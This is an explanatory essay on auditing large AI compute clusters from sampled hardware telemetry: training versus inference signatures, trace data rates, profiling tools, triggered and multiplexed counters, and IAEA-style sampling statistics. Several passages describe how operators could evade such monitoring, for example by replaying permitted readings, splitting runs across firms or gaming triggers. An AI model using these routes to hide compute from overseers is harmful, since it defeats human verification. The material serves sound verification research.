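# Sampled hardware telemetry as audit evidence for large AI compute clusters

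## What an auditor of an AI cluster wants to know

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. These machines produce telemetry, which consists of routine readings such as power draw, temperature and how busy each chip is. Engineers collect it to keep the machines working properly. Over the past few years, researchers have asked whether an outside party could also use telemetry as evidence of what a cluster did, to enforce a government's rules on AI companies or to check an agreement between states. The evidence is always partial, because the chips execute far more instructions than anyone can store and an auditor has to reason from samples.

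If a company declares that its cluster of 10,000 chips spent all of last year answering users' requests, an auditor (the outside party that checks such claims) must find out whether the company also used the cluster to train a large new model. A visit to the building cannot establish this, because the same chips can do both jobs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), one of the first detailed proposals for this kind of monitoring, assumes that the operator (the company or state that runs the cluster) may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The auditor therefore has to expect the records to look compliant even if the operator has broken the rule.

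### The cluster and its two main jobs

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which combine many small arithmetic units with fast memory. A server holds several of them, often eight, plus an ordinary processor, the host, that assigns them work. Network switches connect the servers into a cluster. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, with their power supply and cooling. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "large-scale" only for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and most proposals target work of roughly that size.

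A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in repeated steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model to compute its predictions. In the backward pass, they calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The optimizer update then changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard this as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since the extra arithmetic uses energy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory speed to limit the optimizer update more than arithmetic speed does, and in their measurements of one GPU's supply current the update appears as a short, quiet stretch.

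The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across chips. They usually also divide each batch of examples among groups of chips. The chips must therefore exchange results at every step, and the whole run waits for the slowest one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which heavy computing at high power is followed by communication at lower power, about once a second.

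Inference is the use of a finished model, and it needs only the forward pass. A request begins with prefill, a short burst of arithmetic in which the chips process the prompt. During decode, they then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Serving software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing and has no regular cycle. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as tightly coupled and hard to relocate, and inference as more distributed but needing to stay close to its users.

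The boundary between training and inference is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model first generates large numbers of answers, and the developer then updates the weights according to how those answers scored. Generating the answers is physically inference, so a chip that does nothing but decode may be serving a customer or supplying a training run on other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for governance as developers use more computation at inference time and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

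### Five questions

"Did this cluster train a model?" is really a bundle of questions, and they call for different evidence.

An auditor wants to know whether each chip is present and genuine, and Shavit's inspection procedure starts with this question. The inspector picks a chip at random, compares its serial number with the one on the list, reads its logs, and checks the logging mechanism for signs of tampering. A matching serial number also shows that the operator has not resold the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose counting chips by their unique identifiers and watching them with cameras. These methods don't cover chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat hidden clusters as a separate problem from hidden use of known clusters. Telemetry helps only with known clusters, and finding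 hidden ones depends on supply-chain tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

*Was the chip busy?* Power and utilisation readings show this fairly well if they are genuine. Idle time helps the operator's case, because a chip that draws no power cannot contribute to a training run. Busy time shows very little about what the chip was running.

*What class of work did it do?* Researchers call this workload classification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term both for distinguishing AI work from other computing and for distinguishing the stages of a model's life, from first training to deployment.

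*How much work did the cluster do?* Compute accounting estimates the total number of operations, which matters because several rules apply only to training runs above a set total.

An auditor wants to check the telemetry against the operator's own statement of what work the cluster ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) distinguishes this from classification. A classifier learns from examples of training and judges whether a signal looks like training. The alternative is to record the declared work in advance and test whether later signals depart from that recording. This second test is harder for an operator to evade, because hidden work must resemble one particular job rather than just look unlike training, but it depends entirely on a clean recording of the declared work.

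Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. A chip can be genuine, fully busy and clearly training, and still be running only the small fine-tuning job that its operator declared. The record may correctly show inference, but with a model the operator never mentioned. A declaration can also be accurate and describe something forbidden, as Baker and colleagues point out, in which case the auditor has to examine the model and its data because power readings will not help.

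### Detecting, ruling out, attributing

An audit can end in three different results, and much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Detection means the auditor has positive evidence of a violation. Samples suit this purpose well. In Shavit's design, a single saved fragment of weights from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors only need to examine enough chips to be likely to find one that took part in the run.

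Any such test also raises false alarms, and how many are tolerable depends on who is using it. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a regulator looking for covert training would want to catch every run and would accept more false alarms, whereas a cloud company would set a higher threshold to avoid accusing legitimate customers. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their power meter detects a periodic schedule, which other machinery with a similar cycle can also produce. An alarm is therefore usually the start of an inquiry. Baker and colleagues list escalating responses, from a request for clarification, through focused investigations, to a temporary pause of the cluster.

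Ruling out a violation means making the stronger claim that none above a certain size took place on these chips in this period. The absence of alarms does not establish this. In one of Kimpson's tests, where the reference recording of the declared work was faulty, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms. An auditor who looked only at its output would have concluded that the monitor worked and the cluster was honest.

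Scher and Thiergart give two ways to rule out a large training run. The operator can show that the chips can't perform one, for instance because the links between them are too slow, or it can account for so much of the chips' time that too little remains for a violation. As a hypothetical example of the second way, if the forbidden run would need 5,000 chips for 60 days, it would use 7.2 million chip-hours. That is about 8% of the 87.6 million chip-hours that the example's 10,000 chips have in a year. A few well-chosen hours might be enough to detect the run, but to rule it out, the auditor must account for roughly 92% of the year's chip-hours, including idle ones.

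That argument depends on accurate accounting. If a test sometimes mislabels training as inference, some of the 92% is not accounted for. Scher and Thiergart also concede that, for most classification methods, getting from labelled hours to the conclusion that there is "no room left" is not trivial. Even with accurate labels, the argument may not rule out small-scale activity, which Baker and colleagues expect could be hidden by the measurement error of power meters and similar sensors.

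Attribution means establishing who was responsible. Power curves don't show who ran a workload, so attribution depends on other records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could support regulation, lists attribution among the main uses of the customer and usage records these companies already keep. Baker and colleagues add a less direct method based on duties to report. A cloud company or a host government can be expected to notice a violation on its own machines or territory before a foreign auditor does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the party it names; otherwise, the company or government may itself be complicit.

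### The families of record

A full instruction trace lists every instruction a chip executed, in order. It would be the strongest evidence of what the chip did, though an auditor would still have to work out what the instructions were for. Nobody can keep a full trace for a working cluster, because the chips would produce trace data far faster than any network could carry it or any disk could store it.

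A sampled trace keeps similar detail, but only for some moments or some chips. Shavit proposes something similar, in which the chip's built-in software would interrupt the work at random moments and save a copy of the weights held in memory. The moments must be random because an operator who knows the schedule can prepare for it. A triggered record is a variant that starts only when a set condition is met, such as power above a certain level. It saves a lot of storage but doesn't capture work that never meets the condition.

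Counter readings require far fewer resources. A performance counter is a register on the chip that adds up events, such as bytes moved. The difference between two readings a minute apart is the exact total for that minute, as long as nobody reset the counter, but it doesn't show the order of events within the minute. Other readings give only a current or recent value, so infrequent sampling can miss short changes. Rahman and Tajdari read nine such signals once a second through NVML, the management library for NVIDIA's chips: processor and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between chip and host. None of them exposes the model's weights or its training data.

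An event log records events and when they happened, such as a job starting on particular chips for a particular account, a chip failing, or a technician replacing it. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that cloud companies already store usage data to handle billing, manage their resources and track service agreements. Scher and Thiergart would extend this idea to a registry of everything a data centre's chips worked on. Logs supply the names and purposes that physical readings lack, but each entry is only a claim by whoever controls the logging software.

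An external meter sits outside the chip and ideally belongs to the auditor. Its great advantage is that the operator's software never touches the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. Kimpson and colleagues think a real agreement would rarely allow such close access, so they plan for meters at the rack or the building's power input that take about ten samples a second. Such a meter produces a single series of readings that combines the power used by serving, training and background jobs.

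### Records for engineers and records for auditors

Most on-chip records exist because engineers wanted faster programs or fewer breakdowns, and this affects what else the records can be used for. The tools that produce them differ in how much they slow a job. Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool for examining the small programs that run on a chip, gives far more detail than NVML, but Rahman and Tajdari report that a monitoring scheme built on it added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. An engineer studying one slow program can accept this slowdown for an afternoon, but no operator could run a cluster that way for a year.

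The deeper difference between the engineer and the auditor is how far each can trust the readings. The engineer picks the interesting moment, has no reason to suspect the machine, and can run the program again if a reading looks odd. The auditor needs readings from moments the operator did not pick, and some assurance that nobody altered or left out any of them. Without these, even a temperature reading accurate to within a degree may be worth little as evidence. O'Gara and colleagues raise this problem with the management software that large clusters already use, such as NVIDIA's DCGM, which manages GPUs across a cluster. Such tools give a friendly operator rich information about how the machines are configured, but it is unclear whether anyone could rely on them against an operator willing to tamper.

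### Who is under audit

How far the auditor can trust a record depends heavily on whether the suspect rents the chips or controls them, a distinction Rahman and Tajdari make. A tenant, meaning a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the software that divides machines among customers, or the hardware. The cloud company takes the readings from a level the tenant cannot reach, so a dishonest tenant can change how its programs behave but cannot rewrite the telemetry.

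An operator that owns the hardware controls all of the software, including the software that reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings, or replay those of a permitted job while a hidden one runs, and that no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results for the operator case hold only if special hardware prevents the operator from switching off, altering or faking the readings.

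The tenant can split a training run among several cloud companies so that each holds only part of the evidence. Catching this requires each company to classify the work on its own chips reliably and someone to combine the results.

Many of the largest developers are cloud companies themselves, so the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a large technology company should not escape oversight by labelling its own use "internal". But the provider's records then come from the company being audited, and the auditor should treat them with the same suspicion as its other records. Shavit raises the same difficulty at the level of governments. A government might make several of its firms each contribute a small share of their chips to one training run, so that an audit of any single firm would find little. Shavit proposes monitoring all the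 firms as if they were one very large operator, which takes many more inspections and is probably feasible only for the very largest training runs.

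## Why every instruction cannot be recorded, and what is recorded instead

The size of a full instruction trace is easy to estimate from how many parts of the chip can start an instruction, how often they can do so, and how many bytes each record takes. The H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is a convenient example because the company has published most of these numbers.

### The data rate of one chip

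The server version of the H100 has 132 processor blocks, according to NVIDIA (2022), which calls them streaming multiprocessors. Each block has four schedulers. A scheduler issues each instruction to a warp, a group of 32 threads that execute it together. Slides from NVIDIA on Volta, an earlier design, give each scheduler a limit of one warp per clock cycle, and Modular's *Streaming multiprocessors* gives the same limit for the H100. NVIDIA's preliminary speed for the H100 is 60 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Spread over 16,896 arithmetic units that each perform two operations per cycle, this implies a clock of about 1.78 GHz. With a slightly more cautious 1.7 GHz, the peak is

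132 × 4 × 1.7 billion ≈ 900 billion instructions a second.

At one byte per instruction, the trace from one H100 running at its peak would grow by 0.9 terabytes (TB) a second, or 78 petabytes a day. The link between the chip and its host carries about 64 gigabytes (GB) a second in each direction, so the trace would need 14 times the link's capacity, even if nothing else used the link. If the trace were stored on the chip instead, it would fill the 80 GB of memory in less than a tenth of a second.

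Routine telemetry produces far less data than an instruction trace. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second with no measurable slowdown. At 8 bytes per reading, that is 72 bytes a second per chip, or about 0.6 TB a day for 100,000 chips. A single H100 traced at one byte per instruction would produce the same amount in 0.7 seconds.

Real programs stay below the ceiling of 900 billion. A warp waiting for data from memory can't issue instructions, and a scheduler sits idle when all its warps are waiting. Recent chips also do more work per instruction. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single thread on an H100 can start the transfer of a whole block of data, and that four warps can cooperate on one large matrix multiplication. A chip can therefore do a great deal of arithmetic while issuing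 relatively few instructions.

Compression also reduces the volume of data, although the one-byte figure already assumes a good deal of it. Pan and colleagues print a fragment of H100 machine code in which successive instructions lie 16 bytes apart. Their tracing software uses a general-purpose compression method that shrinks its files by a factor of 27.2 on average. At that ratio, a 16-byte instruction would take up about 0.6 bytes, and the peak rate would still be roughly half a terabyte a second. The comparison is rough because their traces also contain information that the bare instructions do not.

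A larger reduction comes from the structure of the models. A large language model consists mostly of identical blocks, or layers, that run one after another, so engineers can often trace one block and assume the others behave the same way. Pan and colleagues checked this on an H100 with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks. They timed every block, then compared the true total with 32 times the time of a single block. The estimate was within 0.97% of the total for prefill and 3.06% for decode.

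An auditor can't simply use the same shortcut. Pan and colleagues knew which program was running because they had started it, whereas the auditor is trying to find out whether the unrecorded part matches the recorded part. The auditor can still use repetition to make a prediction. If the operator declares a model with 32 identical blocks, records from blocks the auditor picks at random should look alike.

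### Tracing an ordinary processor

Designers of ordinary processors have the same problem on a smaller scale. They solve much of it by leaving out of the trace whatever a decoder, a program with a copy of the software that ran, can reconstruct. From a known starting address, the decoder can follow the instructions in order until it reaches a branch. For a conditional branch, it needs one bit showing whether the processor took the branch. For an indirect jump, whose destination the software computes while running, it needs the destination address.

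Intel Processor Trace, a feature of Intel's chips, works this way. So do N-Trace and E-Trace, the two standard trace formats for RISC-V, an open processor design. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *CTTE*, present an encoder (the circuit that compresses the trace as the processor runs) that can be built for either format.

In their measurements, this method used between 0.21 bits per instruction for a simple loop and 4.90 bits for a program that follows pointers through memory, with the same processor and encoder settings. The difference came from how predictable the jumps were. The number of branches doesn't explain it, because conditional branches made up 12 to 16% of the instructions in all four programs they compared. An idle operating system took around 3 bits per instruction, more than a standard benchmark, because it spends its time on timers and on switching between tasks. The size of a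 trace is therefore a poor guide to how much useful work a processor did.

Weiss and Schulz calculate the required capacity of a trace link by multiplying bits per instruction by instructions per second and dividing by eight. At the H100's peak instruction rate, their range becomes 24 to 550 GB a second. At the low end, the trace would fit through the link to the host, but storage would become the obstacle because one chip would produce about 2 petabytes a day. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a GPU scheduler switches between many warps (up to 16 per scheduler on Volta) and the trace would have to distinguish their execution paths.

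The encoder also takes up space on the chip. In its slimmer versions, CTTE's logic area was 14 or 15% of that of a processor core capable of running Linux. Other research groups have reported about 1% to 9% for their encoders, but Weiss and Schulz warn against comparing these ratios because each group divides by the area of a different core.

To use a compressed trace, an auditor would need the exact software that ran, so the operator would have to hand over its compiled programs along with the trace. When Weiss and Schulz traced Linux on two processor cores, they could not reconstruct the users' programs, because Linux had loaded them at random addresses and there was no listing of the code at those addresses. With both the trace and the programs, the auditor would know which instructions ran but not what data they worked on, since a record of branches does not include it.

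Filtering reduces the volume further. The encoder can compare the current process's identifier with a chosen value and generate trace data only when they match (a process is one running program). Weiss and Schulz tried this with two equally active processes and a buffer of one mebibyte. Filtering out the other process doubled the number of instructions the buffer held from the process they were interested in, from 96,384 to 192,768. For an auditor, the filter setting becomes part of the evidence, because whoever chooses it also decides which programs leave no record.

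Sometimes the trace still arrives faster than the output can carry it. CTTE can't make the processor wait, so it drops data and inserts an error message listing the kinds of message it lost. It then sends a new starting address so the decoder can continue. Weiss and Schulz call this announced loss. Unannounced loss is dangerous because the encoder and decoder keep matching tables of earlier jumps and predictions. If only one of them clears its tables after a gap, the decoder follows the wrong path without reporting an error. Announcing the gap lets an auditor count it as unobserved time instead of accepting a false path as evidence.

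How often gaps occur depends partly on the settings. Weiss and Schulz restricted the output and ran about 100,000 instructions. The encoder lost nothing when it sent a new starting address every 1,024 instructions, but reported 790 losses when it sent them as often as the hardware allows.

### Short bursts of full detail

Another way to reduce the data is to record every instruction for a moment and then none for a long time. *NeuroScalar* (Wadle, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for chip designers who want to know how real users' programs would run on a processor that has not been built. A small circuit captures 100,000 consecutive instructions, called an epoch. For each instruction, it records the instruction's own address, the type of operation, and any memory address and registers it uses. A neural network then estimates how long the instructions would take on the new design.

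In the basic version, the system captures one epoch of 100,000 instructions out of every 75 billion, or about one epoch every 25 seconds. This records one instruction in 750,000. Wadle and colleagues put the slowdown at 0.1%, which falls on the graphics card that runs the neural network. The card analyses about 4 million instructions a second, so each epoch occupies it for 25 milliseconds out of every 25 seconds. The analysis, rather than the recording, limits how often the system can capture an epoch, and a small dedicated accelerator shortens the interval to 4.9 seconds.

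NeuroScalar records ordinary processors, but its sampling fraction can be used for a rough estimate of how much data AI chips would produce. Applied to an H100's peak trace at one byte per instruction, that fraction gives 1.2 megabytes a second, or about 100 GB per chip per day, which one server could store for a while. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce around 10 petabytes a day, some 17,000 times as much as the nine routine readings, so an auditor would probably have to record only a sample of the chips as well as a sample of moments. The moments would also have to be chosen at random, whereas a chip designer can sample at a fixed interval.

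### What the accelerator tools record

Engineers who work on AI chips have various tools for inspecting a running program. None can establish that a chip is present and genuine, because each relies on the machine to identify itself correctly. All can show that the chip was busy while they were recording, but they differ in what they reveal about the class of work, how much was done, and whether it matches the operator's declaration.

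NVBit, an NVIDIA tool for binary instrumentation, comes closest to a full trace. It inserts extra code into a compiled program to record every instruction as it runs. An auditor could use this record to identify the class of work, count the operations and compare the code with the declared program in great detail. But the chip has to run the extra code too. Zarkadas, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Snap & Replay*, rate the overhead of instrumentation as high and point out that it changes how the program uses the hardware, so readings from the chip's own counters are not meaningful while it is running. A large language model runs on a GPU as a sequence of small programs called kernels, and Pan and colleagues, who built their tracer on NVBit, consider the overhead of tracing every kernel prohibitive.

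Tracing can also change the instructions a kernel executes. On recent NVIDIA chips, some warps fetch data while others repeatedly check whether it has arrived. Tracing slows everything down, so the waiting warps check many more times. Pan and colleagues deal with this by running each kernel twice, finding the sections where the instruction counts differ, and keeping a single pass through each waiting loop. This correction is sensible for a simulation, but an auditor should know that even an honest operator's trace will not match the untraced run instruction for instruction.

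Program-counter sampling adds much less overhead. At regular intervals, the hardware records the address of the current instruction, which is held in a register called the program counter. If the program is waiting, the hardware also records why. Engineers can collect these samples on NVIDIA chips through a library called CUPTI. Zarkadas and colleagues rate the overhead as low but note that the samples point to the instruction that is waiting, not to the one that caused the wait.

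This weakness matters less to an auditor than to an engineer. If 30% of the samples fall within one kernel, the chip spent roughly 30% of its time there. An auditor with a copy of the declared program can check whether the kernels and their shares of the time match what that program should produce. The class of work is harder to determine from the samples alone, since both training and inference spend much of their time on matrix multiplication. To identify training, an auditor would look for kernels that belong to the backward pass or the optimizer update. The samples don't count operations, so they help only indirectly with compute accounting.

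AMD's chips offer thread trace, which resembles processor tracing more closely. The hardware writes a timed record of the instructions issued on a selected part of the chip into a memory buffer. The buffer fills quickly, and sooner when more of the chip is traced, so engineers use thread trace to study short stretches of a single kernel. Within such a stretch, the record can show what kind of code ran and whether it was the declared code. It can't be used to estimate the total work, because it leaves out the rest of the chip and nearly all of the running time.

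Nsight Compute, the NVIDIA profiler that is too slow for continuous use on a working cluster, records totals for each kernel instead of a sequence of instructions. NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide* describes a summary of how much of the chip's theoretical maximum a kernel achieved in arithmetic and in memory traffic. An auditor can use the arithmetic figure to estimate how much computation a kernel did. For example, a kernel that ran for 10 milliseconds at 40% of a maximum of 1,000 trillion operations per second carried out about 4 trillion operations. The pattern of totals across kernels is also evidence of the class of work, and an auditor can compare it with a profile of the declared program.

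Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own use, have no hardware for program-counter sampling, but they do have a unit that measures each high-level operation, such as a matrix multiplication or an exchange of data between chips. Zarkadas and colleagues rate the overhead as low and say the unit's buffer size limits how fine the measurements can be. A list of operations and their durations would work well for recognising the class of work and checking a declaration. If the list covered the whole period, an auditor could also use it to estimate the amount of work.

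For engineers, such a list is often too coarse. In one of Google's language models, it showed that an operation called All-Gather took 13.3% of the running time and that the chip spent about 40% of that time waiting for data, but not why. Zarkadas and colleagues built Snap & Replay to find out. They paused the chip at a chosen address, called a breakpoint, then ran it one instruction at a time and recorded each instruction. They also saved the contents of any register or memory region that an instruction read before the recorded code had written to it. These starting values and the recorded instructions were enough to repeat the computation in a simulator.

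A typical record holds 100,000 to 600,000 instructions, which covers a couple of model layers. In the All-Gather case, 100,000 instructions were enough to trace most of the waiting to nine small transfers, which fetched the addresses of other chips. After Google's engineers removed these transfers, the operation ran 15% faster.

Snap & Replay could give an auditor very strong evidence about the class of work and whether it matches the declaration. The simulator reproduces the computation from its actual inputs, and Zarkadas and colleagues check that it follows the same sequence of instructions as the chip did. But the inputs may include model weights or users' data, and the simulator is normally the chip designer's trade secret. The researchers have so far used the method only in a separate test environment, because pausing a model that serves customers would delay its answers too much, but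 they see no technical barrier to using it in production. The method does not measure the total amount of work, because engineers choose the breakpoint after using other tools to find where to look.

### Counters that take turns

A performance counter adds up every event between two readings, so it seems to avoid the problem of missing moments, but a chip has many more kinds of event to count than registers to count them with. Zarkadas and colleagues give this shortage of registers as one of the main limits of counter-based tools.

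Engineers have two ways around it. They can run the same kernel several times and count different events in each run, which is how Nsight Compute collects large sets of counters and one reason it is so slow. This also assumes that the kernel behaves the same way each time. The alternative is multiplexing, in which groups of events take turns on the available registers while the program runs once. The software then scales up each count according to how long that event had a register:

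estimated total = events counted × (total time ÷ time spent counting).

If a multiplexed counter recorded 2 billion events while running for a quarter of the period, the estimate for the whole period is 8 billion, of which 6 billion are extrapolated. The result looks like an exact total, but it is based on a sample and is accurate only if the program behaved similarly while the counter was off.

AI training can break this condition because it is so regular. Suppose each training step takes one second, with computing in the first half and communication in the second. Two groups of events take turns being counted, switching every half second, and the group that includes data sent to other chips is counted during the computing half. The record will show almost no communication. If the groups start half a second later, the estimate will be about double the true amount. Collecting data for longer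 doesn't help as long as the two cycles stay in step.

Randomizing the order of the groups prevents this kind of alignment, though the estimate will still vary by chance. Multiplexing also affects comparisons between counters. For example, if the counters for bytes moved and arithmetic operations on a chip were never active at the same time, the ratio of bytes to operations combines measurements from different moments. An auditor can't detect either problem from the scaled totals alone, and also needs the original counts, the time each counter was active, and the order in which the counters ran.

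### Records that start on a trigger

In production, engineers usually collect lightweight readings all the time and detailed records only when they need them. Meta's open-source tools Dynolog and Kineto work together in this way. Dynolog is a monitoring program that runs on each server. Kineto is a library within PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, that records a timeline of which kernels ran and when. When an engineer, or another program acting on a rule, sends Dynolog a request, it starts a Kineto recording. The detailed recording doesn't slow the job until it is requested, and then does so only for a short time.

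A timeline of a few training steps can show that the chip was busy, what class of work it was doing, and whether the kernels match the declared program. It can't show how much work the cluster did or how common that kind of work was, because the trigger determines which moments are recorded.

Suppose two clusters each run for 1,000 chip-hours and start a recording whenever power rises above a certain level. The first cluster spends 100 hours on training, crossing the level once every 10 hours, and 900 hours on inference, crossing it once every 90 hours. The second cluster spends 500 hours on each and crosses the level once every 50 hours in both.

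| | Training hours | Recordings of training | Inference hours | Recordings of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 100 | 10 | 900 | 10 |
| Second cluster | 500 | 10 | 500 | 10 |

Each cluster produces 20 recordings, half of which show training, but training took up 10% of the time in the first cluster and 50% in the second. An auditor who has only the recordings can't tell the two apart. To calculate the true share of time spent on training, the auditor would need to know how often each kind of work sets off the trigger, which depends on the operator's programs. More recordings of the same kind would not help, since 2,000 of them could show the same even split.

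If the cluster also keeps a continuous, low-overhead log of how long each chip spends above the power level, and starts recordings at random moments within that time, the auditor can estimate what share of the high-power hours went to training. To cover the hours below that level, the auditor also needs some recordings that start at random times regardless of what the chip is doing. Triggered recordings can then supplement the random ones by catching rare events that random sampling would probably miss.

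An empty triggered record is also hard to interpret, because the event may not have happened or the trigger may have been unable to detect it. Weiss and Schulz had this problem when they tried to show that two processor cores were running different processes. The identifier they relied on appears in the trace only when a core changes it, and in one recording both cores had made their only change before it began. The identifier starts at zero on both cores, so the cores appeared to be sharing a process when they were not.

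The researchers guarded against a similar mistake when they tested the process filter. A recording that showed nothing from the second process could mean that the filter had worked or that the process had stopped. They therefore repeated the test with a deliberately broken filter, and the second process reappeared. An auditor can test a trigger the same way, by running a job that should set it off, at a time the operator does not choose, and checking that a recording appears.

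## What the mathematics of sampling allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor can use a random sample to calculate how likely the sample was to include a violation of a given size, and how large a violation it could have missed. Both calculations are short, but they are valid only under conditions that a real cluster may not meet.

### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose a share f of a cluster's servers took part in forbidden work, and an inspector who examines one of them will always recognise it. A server picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − f. If the inspector makes n independent picks, all of them are innocent with probability (1 − f)^n, so

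chance of catching at least one offender = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the servers are offenders, 100 inspections give a 63% chance of catching one and 299 give a 95% chance.

This formula allows the inspector to pick the same server twice, which would be a waste of effort. Nuclear inspectors use a version that avoids this. Suppose there are N servers, d of them offenders, and the inspector examines n different ones. Any particular offender escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all d escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspector will accept a chance β of missing them all, solving for n gives

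n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, gives this formula in its safeguards glossary. There, the items are containers of material, and d is the smallest number a state would have to falsify to obtain enough material to concern inspectors. For 100 offending servers among 10,000 and a 5% chance of missing them, the formula gives 295.1, which the glossary's rule rounds up to 296.

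A 1982 IAEA statistics manual applies the formula to a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each holding 20 kg of uranium. Diverting 1,500 kg would mean falsifying 75 items, and inspecting 470 items would detect this with 95% probability. The formula is an approximation that overstates the number of inspections needed. A closer approximation in the same manual reduces the 296 server inspections to 294. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* finds that the exact calculation saves at most three samples in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

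The size of the cluster hardly matters if the share of offending servers stays the same. With 10,000 offenders among a million servers, the inspector needs 300 inspections instead of 296. But if there are still 100 offenders among the million, the inspector needs 29,514. Sampling therefore works well for finding violations that involve a noticeable share of the cluster, but poorly for smaller ones.

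Splitting a training run among data centres would not improve an operator's chance of escaping detection, as long as the auditor samples every data centre at the rate designed for the whole run. The IAEA manual examines a similar case, a plant with seven groups of material, where the inspectors choose each group's sample as if the whole 1,500 kg might be missing from it. In one scenario, a diverter takes the material from three groups, and the chances of escaping detection in each are 45%, 14% and 81%. The diverter has to escape in all three, and the product is 4.9%, slightly below the 5% the inspectors had accepted.

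The same arithmetic applies to parts of a computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a customer check a company's fine-tuning or inference by verifying recorded blocks of the work. If someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 10 at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one tampered block. Checking about 29 raises this to 95%.

### Sampling a large training run

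For telemetry, the natural unit is a window, a short stretch of one chip's time. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report their runs. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak that Shavit assumes for an H100, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

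or 5 × 10^10 windows of five seconds. An auditor who samples one window in a billion can expect about 50 from this run, and the chance of getting none is far below one in a trillion. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the auditor would collect only about 630 windows in a whole year.

At the same sampling rate, a run one hundredth the size would appear in half a sampled window on average, and the auditor would have a 39% chance of detecting any of it.

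The IAEA glossary treats the probability of detection as the probability that the sample includes a falsified item (selection) multiplied by the probability that the inspector recognises it (identification). For the large run, even a very low sampling rate makes selection practically certain. Nearly all the difficulty is in identification, because the auditor has to recognise five seconds of forbidden training among hundreds of windows of permitted work.

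Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine if each chip saved evidence of its work at random moments, on average once every ten days. A chip that has spent 30 days on a forbidden run then has a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of holding some evidence of it. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations spread over a year would occupy about 4,030 of an operator's 100,000 H100s. Inspecting one chip chosen at random would have about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence of the run (0.040 × 0.95), and inspecting 60 chips a year would have a 90% chance. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would occupy only ten chips for a year, so inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips for the same chance of catching it.

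An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit shows that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because more inspections take place during the run. Using more chips for less time raises the chance. If runs up to some size are legal, evidence from the early part of a run can't prove a violation, since the operator might have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

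### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditor examines 3,000 random windows and finds only declared work. If undeclared work took up a share f of all chip-time, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)^3000, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that undeclared work took up no more than about 0.1% of chip-time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean windows is a quick way to get the same limit.

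The 95% confidence level means that if undeclared work had taken up more than 0.1%, a sample this clean would have occurred less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the operator is honest, which also depends on what else the auditor knows.

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 0.1% share of the year's chip time is equivalent to 100 chips working on something undeclared all year. The cluster provides 3.15 × 10^12 chip-seconds in a year. A thousandth of that, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly four times the compute used to train GPT-3.

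The table shows how many windows the auditor must sample to rule out runs of different sizes on this cluster with 95% confidence, if every sampled window tests clean. The last column is for a test that misses half of the windows that contain a violation.

| Size of run (operations) | Share of the year's chip-time | Clean windows needed, perfect test | Clean windows needed, test that misses half |
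|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 7.9% | 37 | 75 |
| 10^25 | 0.79% | 377 | 755 |
| 10^24 | 0.079% | 3,780 | 7,560 |
| 10^23 | 0.0079% | 37,800 | 75,600 |

Random sampling greatly reduces the work required for the chip-hour accounting that Scher and Thiergart proposed, because the auditor can estimate how much of the year went to permitted work without classifying every hour.

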